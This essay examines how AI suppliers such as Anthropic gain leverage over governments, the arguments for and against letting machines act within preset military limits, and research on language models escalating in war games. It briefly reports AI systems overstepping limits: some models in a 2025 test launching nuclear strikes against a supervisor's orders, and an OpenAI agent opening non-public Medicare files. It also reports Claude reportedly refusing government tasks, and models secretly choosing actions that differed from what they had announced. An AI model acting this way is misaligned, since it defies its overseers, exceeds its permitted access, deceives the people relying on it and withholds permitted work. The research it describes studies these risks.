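If AI companies earned much of the income that states tax, they would probably have more influence over those states. Some legal scholars think that suppliers are already hard to control. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) draws on Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who points out that large companies can move between jurisdictions, while the agencies that police them are often small and limited to one territory or sector.

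Governments are also these companies' customers. A police force that uses facial recognition on its own citizens may prefer to keep the details secret, and trade secret law gives the supplier a reason to refuse disclosure. The public body that should be questioning the company then shares its interest in secrecy. Veitch quotes the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, who said in 2021 that its mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". An agency that kept all its cases in one company's system would find it expensive to leave, even if it had the legal right to.

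Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is becoming "a-legal". Unlike an illegal act, which the law recognises and forbids, an a-legal act is neither legal nor illegal. Software is not a legal person, has no intentions that a court could establish and does not fear punishment, so on this view legal rules can't govern what it does.

Veitch's claim seems too strong. A dog is not a legal person either, but when it bites somebody, a court can make the owner pay. The claim is more convincing for AI agents that run on decentralised networks and control their own money, because a court may be unable to find an owner. But governments mostly buy AI from companies with a registered address and a legal department. The difficulty with these companies is that officials lack the information, or the will, to use the laws they have.

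Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that the systems are conscious. They argue that software which screens job applicants or approves loans already exercises a kind of power that people used to associate with institutions. In their view, lawmakers miss this because they treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and mostly regulate it when somebody puts it to use, after the developer has made the important design choices.

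A government that buys AI can inspect a finished model and reject it, but it had no say in what the developer trained the model to do or refuse. Calling the model an actor may not help. A company whose software has harmed someone would welcome the argument that the software acted on its own, and a court can fine the company but not the model.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) shows how much leverage a supplier has in practice. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, the company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and talks over putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform broke down that September. According to Anthropic's court petition,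 summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and the company agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. WFMD, a US radio station, reported President Trump as saying that the country would never let such a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later described Anthropic's restrictions as much broader than the company does. In remarks on CNBC, reproduced in Freedom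 Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" a demand for unrestricted access. He accepted that operational decisions belong to the military, but said the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Since the disputed uses were not supposed to happen anyway, each side could ask why the other would not give way. But the legal limits on surveillance are partly open to interpretation, and the government's own lawyers usually interpret them first.

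The administration could have let the contract end, but it turned instead to a rarely used law on supply-chain security, as Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out. On 27 February and 3 March 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. They told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures and calls the record behind the government's justification for them "slim".

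Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin first granted a preliminary injunction (*Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). In August she struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public statements about AI, which the First Amendment protects.

In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. The judges declined because they did not want to manage the Pentagon's purchase of AI during an active military conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

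The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but it held that the statute turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the central finding, that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also cited times when Claude had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

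This reasoning applies to every developer, since they all train their models and most issue updates, so any of them could in theory do what the Pentagon feared. Anthropic makes a similar complaint in its 13 October petition for a rehearing. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* quotes the company's argument that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

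On 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's petition for rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. In the meantime, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. It bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, though other federal agencies may still use Claude.

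The outcome so far doesn't suggest that a supplier can dictate terms to the US government. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer, and it says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. The state's position was weaker in the short run, because a military can quickly decide to replace a supplier but still depends on it until the replacement works. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

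### Files on an Australian Medicare portal

AI companies can also create problems for a government without any dispute over a contract. In June 2026 an AI agent (software that carries out a series of steps by itself) belonging to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In such a case, the government's own logs might show that someone had opened the files, but the developer is likely to hold the best record of what the agent was trying to do. Unless the government notices the intrusion first, a minister or a parliament can't start questioning the developer about it until the developer decides to report it.

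### What governments can do, and who checks the supplier

States have powers that no company has. They can pass laws that require developers to report incidents or open their records to inspectors. They can also compel companies to serve them. The US Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, although it is doubtful whether he could use it to make a company retrain a model. A government can also buy from a competitor, build its own model, or run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, on its own computers. The developer can't withdraw or change that copy, but it still has whatever behavior the developer trained into it.

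These options are much better for some states than for others. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because several other American companies make comparable models and want its business. A smaller country may have to choose between foreign suppliers, none of which depends much on its business. Few governments can muster the engineers, chips and electricity needed to build a model, so a state may need considerable capacity before it can stop depending on its suppliers.

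One objection to letting suppliers set limits at all is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei, who answers to a board and shareholders. Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He objects to a company becoming essential to the military and then keeping control over lawful uses of its product. Many people who dislike mass surveillance may be glad that Anthropic refused to help with it, but the argument for its right to refuse is much the same as the argument for letting another supplier stop its model from enforcing a tax on AI companies.

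Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to help is different from giving orders. The company can't put anybody under surveillance or stop the Pentagon from buying another model. Its refusal works like an official's refusal, with the same benefits and dangers. The comparison holds only while the government has other suppliers, because a sole supplier's refusal would amount to a veto.

How the company refuses also matters. A government can see a restriction in a contract and reject it before signing. If the restriction is in the model, an officer may discover it in the middle of an operation, or may not realise that the model gave her a weaker answer than it could have. The Pentagon's fear of hidden restrictions is therefore reasonable, whatever one thinks of how it treated Anthropic. Citizens have a similar reason to distrust a government's promise to act only within the law if they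 can't find out how it interprets the law. Congress could deal with much of this by writing the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into statute. The company would then have less reason to insist on its own terms, and the courts could enforce something more definite than a contract.

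## The case for letting machines act within preset limits

If Congress restricted autonomous weapons, the law would bind only American forces. Some defence writers worry that a country that restrained its machines could lose to rivals that did not. These writers would let machines make decisions, within preset limits, wherever an opponent might otherwise win before an official had decided.

### An opponent with no human step

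The officer in the earlier example needs five minutes to decide, while software does everything else in 30 seconds. If her opponent lets software make the decision too, in 10 seconds, his cycle lasts 40 seconds and hers lasts five and a half minutes, so he acts about eight times for each time she does. She may choose well and still lose, because the situation has changed by the time she gives her order.

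The idea that speed is power is older than AI. In *The velocity of war and why faster isn't always smarter*, Owen, a former British intelligence officer who favours slowing down, recounts the French theorist Paul Virilio's view that power belonged to whoever could move fastest from identifying a target to destroying it. The Cipher Brief objects to human approval only where the difference in speed settles the outcome, and accepts that people should go on making most defence decisions, including those in planning and logistics. It also points out that human approval used to have no disadvantage, because no software could carry out the whole sequence by itself.

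The argument holds even if the opponent isn't unusually ruthless. Two states might both prefer that each keep its officers in the loop. But a small change to the code can turn a decision-support system into an autonomous one, so neither can check what the other has done. Each therefore has a reason to take its own officers out of the loop in case the other already has.

Supporters can also argue that preset limits improve accountability. An officer who approves forty recommendations in an hour can explain very few of them. If a commander instead spends two days with engineers and lawyers deciding what a system may attack, she can write down her reasons, and a court or parliament can examine them later.

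### Cyber defence and the shrinking time to exploit

The case is clearest in computer networks, where attacks are fast and a mistaken response usually does repairable damage. The Cipher Brief relies on the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers that measures the mean time between a software vulnerability's publication and the first observed attack that exploits it. By its count, that time fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and then a week and a day during 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall to one hour later in 2026 and one minute by 2028.

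Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, has published a similar measure based on its own data. Its average was 63 days for 2018 and 2019, 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and five days for 2023, so it fell below a week about three years before the Clock's did. The two don't measure exactly the same thing, since Mandiant counts from the release of a patch. Both averages have fallen steeply, but the Clock's dates deserve little weight, and its hour and minute figures are extrapolations. Neither average includes the many vulnerabilities that nobody ever exploits.

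The figures also don't show that human approval is what slows defenders down. The Cipher Brief gives the example of software that writes a patch and then waits for a person to review it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days after patches became available to fix half of the serious vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using. An hour-long review would be a very small part of that time. The figures describe hackers in general, and don't show that any government has stopped requiring its own officers to approve actions.

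Delegation makes more sense when an intruder is already inside a network. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic says its Mythos model can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities with little or no human input. An attacker with such a tool could move through the network before an analyst finished reading the first alert.

Whether software should act without asking depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *L* the loss from waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. The software should act at once when

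*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that locking an innocent employee's laptop for an hour costs £50, and waiting while a thief copies files costs £100,000. The software should lock the laptop even if there is only one chance in 2,000 that the alert is real. If the computer runs equipment in a hospital, a false alarm might also cost £100,000, and the software should wait unless the alert is more likely than not to be real. An official can use these estimates to set limits in advance, such as allowing the software to isolate any office computer for an hour but never to touch hospital systems or strike back outside the government's network.

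### Missile defences that already fire automatically

Navies accepted this reasoning decades ago. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit them. Once the crew switch it to automatic mode, nobody approves individual shots. The larger Aegis system on American warships and land-based Patriot batteries also have automatic modes.

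An officer who had to approve each burst of fire from a ship's Phalanx gun would approve it too late. A missile skimming the waves at 300 metres a second might come over the horizon 25 kilometres away, which gives the crew less than 90 seconds. Phalanx can hit it only over roughly the last 1.5 kilometres, which the missile covers in about five seconds. A supersonic missile at 900 metres a second would cover that distance in less than two.

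The captain exercises her judgement earlier, when she decides where, when and against what the gun may fire. She can restrict it to objects that approach from the open sea and fly towards the ship above a certain speed. She can also leave it in automatic mode only while she expects an attack, and switch it off before her own helicopter returns. Each limit works because she knows what else is likely to be there. Very little apart from a missile flies low and fast straight at a warship at sea, but the same settings could kill hundreds of people near an airport. A commander who sent an autonomous weapon into a city for a week would also have set an area, a duration and a target type, but she could hardly predict what it would hit.

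Supporters can add that human approval has a poor record of its own. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

The Department of War (2026) has adopted part of this argument. Its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, dated 9 January 2026, directs the American armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It describes military AI as a race and tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here presumably means how well a model pursues the aims people intend.

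The strategy sets up seven projects. Agent Network will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Swarm Forge will test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. GenAI.mil will give commercial models to about three million staff. Each project's leader must report monthly on how fast the project deploys systems and how long its operational cycle takes.

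Several orders are meant to remove obstacles. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that isn't in statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to be eliminated. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", the demand that Anthropic resisted.

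Most of this concerns how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast a weapon fires. The public text doesn't tell commanders to stop approving strikes. It doesn't mention human control of weapons, which the department covers separately in Directive 3000.09. But monthly reports on cycle time will put more pressure on officers to decide faster.

The strategy also weakens the argument it uses for preset limits. A commander can set sensible limits only if she knows how the system behaves inside them, and she learns that from testing. If the model changes every few months and a board can waive the tests, her limits may be based on a system she no longer has. Congress may supply some of what the strategy leaves out. The House and Senate committee versions of the 2026 defence bill both called for AI governance frameworks and teams to oversee and assess models, according to the Institute for National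 Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March one shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, and both crew died. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The Patriot computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this category were too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have, and a jet descending towards its airfield met them. The Tornado didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault. The battery was also working alone, because much of its communications equipment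 was still on its way from the United States. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

A person therefore approved the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. The plane was classed as a missile only because somebody had set that category too widely, and the person approving the shot could do little within a minute to discover the mistake. The F/A-18 case came closer to full automation. In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes how headquarters told a crew to make their launchers ready after a false missile track appeared. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

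The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. Its designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq it engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Even if it had mistaken only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

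The limits failed because the designers had planned carefully for the war they expected, and the army was fighting a different one. Supporters of preset limits can reply that better settings would have saved all three men. Narrower criteria would probably have saved the Tornado, and automatic mode made little sense with so many friendly aircraft nearby. But a commander who sets limits for a new system will also have to predict the war it will be used in, with less experience to draw on.

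### When two automated forces meet

Limits can also fail when each side's settings are reasonable by themselves. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two sellers on Amazon each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. Seller A's software set its price at 0.9983 times seller B's, presumably to undercut B. Seller B's software set its price at about 1.2706 times A's, perhaps because B planned to buy A's copy if a customer ordered one. Each round raised the price by about 27%, and it passed $23 million before anybody stepped in.

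The same calculation applies to two armed forces. If each side's software answers an attack with *r* times the force it detects, the fighting dies down when the product of the two values of *r* is less than one and grows when it is more than one. Suppose both sides allow a reply 20 per cent stronger than the attack. After twenty replies, the force is about 38 times its original size. At five seconds a reply, that takes less than two minutes. Two systems set to match each attack exactly would escalate at the same rate if their sensors overestimated its force by 20 per cent.

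Some analysts call this a "flash war". Each government should cap the force its machines may use, but a cap on missiles does little about a cyberattack that the missiles provoke. An army can test its software against a simulated enemy, but the real enemy's rules are secret, so a crisis may be the first proper test of how the two systems interact.

Nobody has recorded a war that began this way. The best evidence that fast systems can behave like this comes from financial markets.

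### The crash of 6 May 2010

The American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. At 2:32 pm an investment company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

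The 9 per cent was a preset limit meant to stop the program from selling more than the market could absorb, on the assumption that high volume meant plenty of buyers. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

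The futures fell more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some sold for a cent, but most were back near their earlier prices by three o'clock. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

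People still argue about what caused the US stock market's flash crash on May 6, 2010. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to misleading the market that day with large orders that he meant to cancel. An army could similarly feed false signals to an enemy's software.

Regulators soon introduced more halts. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in certain shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. That rule was later replaced by price bands, which block trades at prices too far from a share's recent average. Regulators also tightened the market-wide halts, which now stop trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7 or 13 per cent and for the rest of the day after a fall of 20 per cent. Market-wide halts stopped trading four times in March 2020.

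A badly designed halt can make a panic worse. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them within a week. Investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped, which made a stop more likely. Generals who expected an automatic pause in the fighting might likewise rush to strike before it began.

Supporters of delegation can fairly point out that a machine stopped the fall, since no official could have intervened in time. But the exchange could do this because every order for those contracts passed through its computers. It could see both sides' moves, stop them both at once and later cancel some of the trades. Its members had accepted those powers to trade there. Rival states have no such intermediary. No organisation can watch both armies' machines or switch them off, and nobody can cancel the sinking of a ship. If one side pauses alone, the other can use the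 pause to attack.

States have weaker substitutes. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on rules for encounters between their navies in 1972. These give people ways to talk, which helps only if the fighting lasts long enough for someone to use them. A state could also design its own weapons to stop after a certain number of shots unless an officer renews permission to fire. That would slow an accidental exchange, but it would leave a gap in the state's defences during a real attack.

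### Language models in simulated crises

An anti-missile gun can shoot down an airliner or fail to save a ship, but it doesn't plan military campaigns. Projects such as Agent Network bring language models closer to decisions about whether and how to escalate, and researchers have begun to test how models make such decisions.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. In each game, one of five models ran all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate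 Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 test of 12 newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

The study that attracted the most attention was *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. Payne gave each of the 30 possible actions a hidden score, from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (full strategic nuclear war).

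At least one side crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use, a score of 450, in 95 per cent of games. Some actions above that score are threats rather than attacks, so the figure may overstate use. In 76 per cent of games a side reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95 per cent as threats. This has caused some confusion, because the paper reports 95 per cent both for tactical use and for games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

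| Model | Crossed the tactical threshold | Reached strategic threats | Reached full strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose full strategic war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. The opponent saw the action but couldn't tell that it was an accident. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

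The effect of deadlines matters most for preset limits. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Anyone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The rules probably explain some of the results. On each turn the side that had escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so conceding was close to choosing to lose. Panda and Reddie (2026) offer another explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down or accept defeat. They also argue that we can learn about models from games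 between them, but very little about how human leaders would behave.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran the closest later check of Payne's study. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could make any move and set their own aims. They avoided war in the first version and in a second, where one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third, where one state had instructions to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and changed several things from Payne's design, so they don't claim to know which change mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with a single model to find out.

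A much larger test used single questions instead of games. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. On questions about how far to escalate, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent.

Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95 per cent arises because each game has many moves. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two moves a turn. If each of 31 moves had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, a game would have a 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent, chance of at least one. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the models, the opponents and the rewards for escalating.

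The models' inconsistency should worry a commander more than anything else Jensen and colleagues found. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

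These experiments can't show how likely a real war is. The games had no real consequences, and a military system would have its own instructions, data and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results can't show whether officials would have chosen better. The games also provide little evidence about a gun that can only shoot at missiles near one ship. They are better evidence against giving a model a broad aim, such as winning a dispute, and trusting that its good behaviour in earlier tests will continue.

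### Pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that people will stay in control of such decisions. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the principle in November 2024.

This is also where the competitive argument is weakest. A country with nuclear submarines that can survive a surprise attack doesn't have to respond within minutes, so it gains little by removing the human decision. Countries that depend on missiles in fixed silos have more reason to hurry, because an attack could destroy the missiles before launch.

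The pledges differ in scope. In October 2025 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A Pentagon statement in February 2026 mentioned only the decision itself. None of the pledges lets another state inspect the systems or covers the conventional fighting that might lead to a nuclear crisis. A president could keep the narrower promise and still rely on a model for the warning, a forecast of the enemy's next move and a ranked list of responses.

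## The case for reserving some decisions to people

The nuclear pledges reserve for people the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Red Cross, several campaign groups and a number of philosophers would reserve other decisions too, above all the decision to kill a particular person. Their reasons concern law, blame, dignity and the political value of delay. These reasons fail under different conditions, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

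On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians as they ran for shelter in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that AI was guiding the drone and its operators had no control over it. Its developers had trained it to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station, but it miscalculated its path and exploded close to the three people. Moffett calls this the first reported use of an autonomous weapon against civilians, although he accepts that they were not its target.

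### Judging a particular attack

Under international humanitarian law, the rules for conduct in war, attackers have duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means checking the target, choosing methods that spare civilians and calling off the attack if the facts change.

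An attacker can't settle these questions once for a whole type of target. Suppose that bombing a certain bridge would probably kill four civilians. The attack may be lawful on Tuesday, when an enemy brigade is about to cross, but unlawful on Thursday, when the brigade has gone another way, even though the bridge looks the same.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the main guardian of the Geneva Conventions, thinks autonomous weapons make such judgements much harder. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2021) explains that these weapons strike when their sensors match something to a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. Mirjana Spoljaric (2024), the ICRC's president, asked a conference in Vienna how users could tell that an attack would not cause excessive civilian harm if they can't be sure what the weapon will hit or when.

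Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, said in an interview in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a weapon that circles until it detects an enemy radar may dive onto one on infrastructure that civilians also use. He also said that a soldier may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight after somebody activates the weapon but before it fires. The law protects the soldier as soon as he surrenders or can no longer fight, but the weapon may not detect the change.

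The best reply is that a commander can use her judgement earlier, as a ship's captain does with a Phalanx gun. Gisel agrees that the risks are fairly limited in that case. Russia and the United States go further and argue that existing law is enough, according to The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*.

Human soldiers also break these rules, sometimes deliberately. At My Lai in 1968, American troops murdered hundreds of unarmed Vietnamese villagers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot could behave better than a frightened soldier because it doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has identified its target. If he is right about some future robot, insisting on a human soldier would lead to more civilian deaths.

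A commander can judge an attack in advance only where they can predict what the weapon will meet. In 2022, states discussed a draft text recognising that complying with the law requires human judgement about the particular context. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2022) welcomed that text. Much of the disagreement is about when a person must exercise this judgement, which the wording doesn't settle.

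### Who can fairly take the blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the gap its name. His argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for using it, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
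3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Therefore it can cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is the software that controls the lifts in an office tower. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and don't show that the programmer did anything wrong. If it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, it isn't clear whom he should blame. Supervision wouldn't help, since nobody can follow 16 lifts in a 90-floor building fast enough to correct them. Matthias thought society couldn't do without such machines, and he didn't want to ban them. He thought law and moral practice would have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

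Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued from the gap that autonomous weapons should not be used at all. He imagined an aircraft run by AI that correctly identifies enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and deliberately bombs them, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too expensive.

1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers can't, if they warned the army of the system's limits or if it learned to make choices they could not have predicted.
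3. The commander can't, if the machine really chose its own target.
4. The machine can't, because responsibility implies the possibility of punishment, and a machine that can't suffer can't be punished.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such machines in war.

Sparrow's moral case depends mostly on the first premise. He thinks that if nobody answers for an enemy's death, we treat him "like vermin", and that his relatives are entitled to know who killed him and why. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that his commander doesn't control, but he is too young to bear the blame for them. An army could still blame the commander for everything the child does, but Sparrow thinks this would be unfair.

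It is often fair to blame a commander for what happens when she releases a weapon she can't predict. She is in much the same position as a zookeeper who lets a tiger loose in a shopping centre. People would blame the zookeeper because she can't control whom it bites. Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and says the same was true of the autonomous weapons of his day.

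The reply is weaker if the weapon was reliable. Suppose it had passed every test, she used it only as its makers advised, and it still attacked a surrendering platoon for reasons nobody can reconstruct. She wasn't reckless. But armies already have accidents for which nobody is to blame, and Sparrow allows for those. He objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find a responsible person, and a well-tested weapon would presumably cause few such deaths. Many AI models also stop learning before anybody uses them, which makes testing more informative than Matthias's third premise suggests.

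*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to say a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. If the decisions are genuine, the weapon is to blame, and otherwise the people behind it are. This seems too simple, because children can make genuine decisions without being fully responsible for them. But Sparrow's argument requires machines to be in that middle position too, and it's hard to see why a drone that matches shapes to a list of targets would be.

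The deaths in Zaporizhzhia don't obviously involve a responsibility gap. Somebody decided to send drones that search for fuel canisters into a city. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, and the people who approved that category of target are the obvious suspects. They might never face a court, but that would also be true if they had used an ordinary missile.

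Criminal law may not hold anyone liable for harm done by an autonomous weapon, even when someone is morally responsible. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, so a commander who was careless with such a weapon might escape conviction. Another rule holds commanders liable for crimes they should have prevented, but it was written for human subordinates and depends on a subordinate committing a crime, which a drone can't do.

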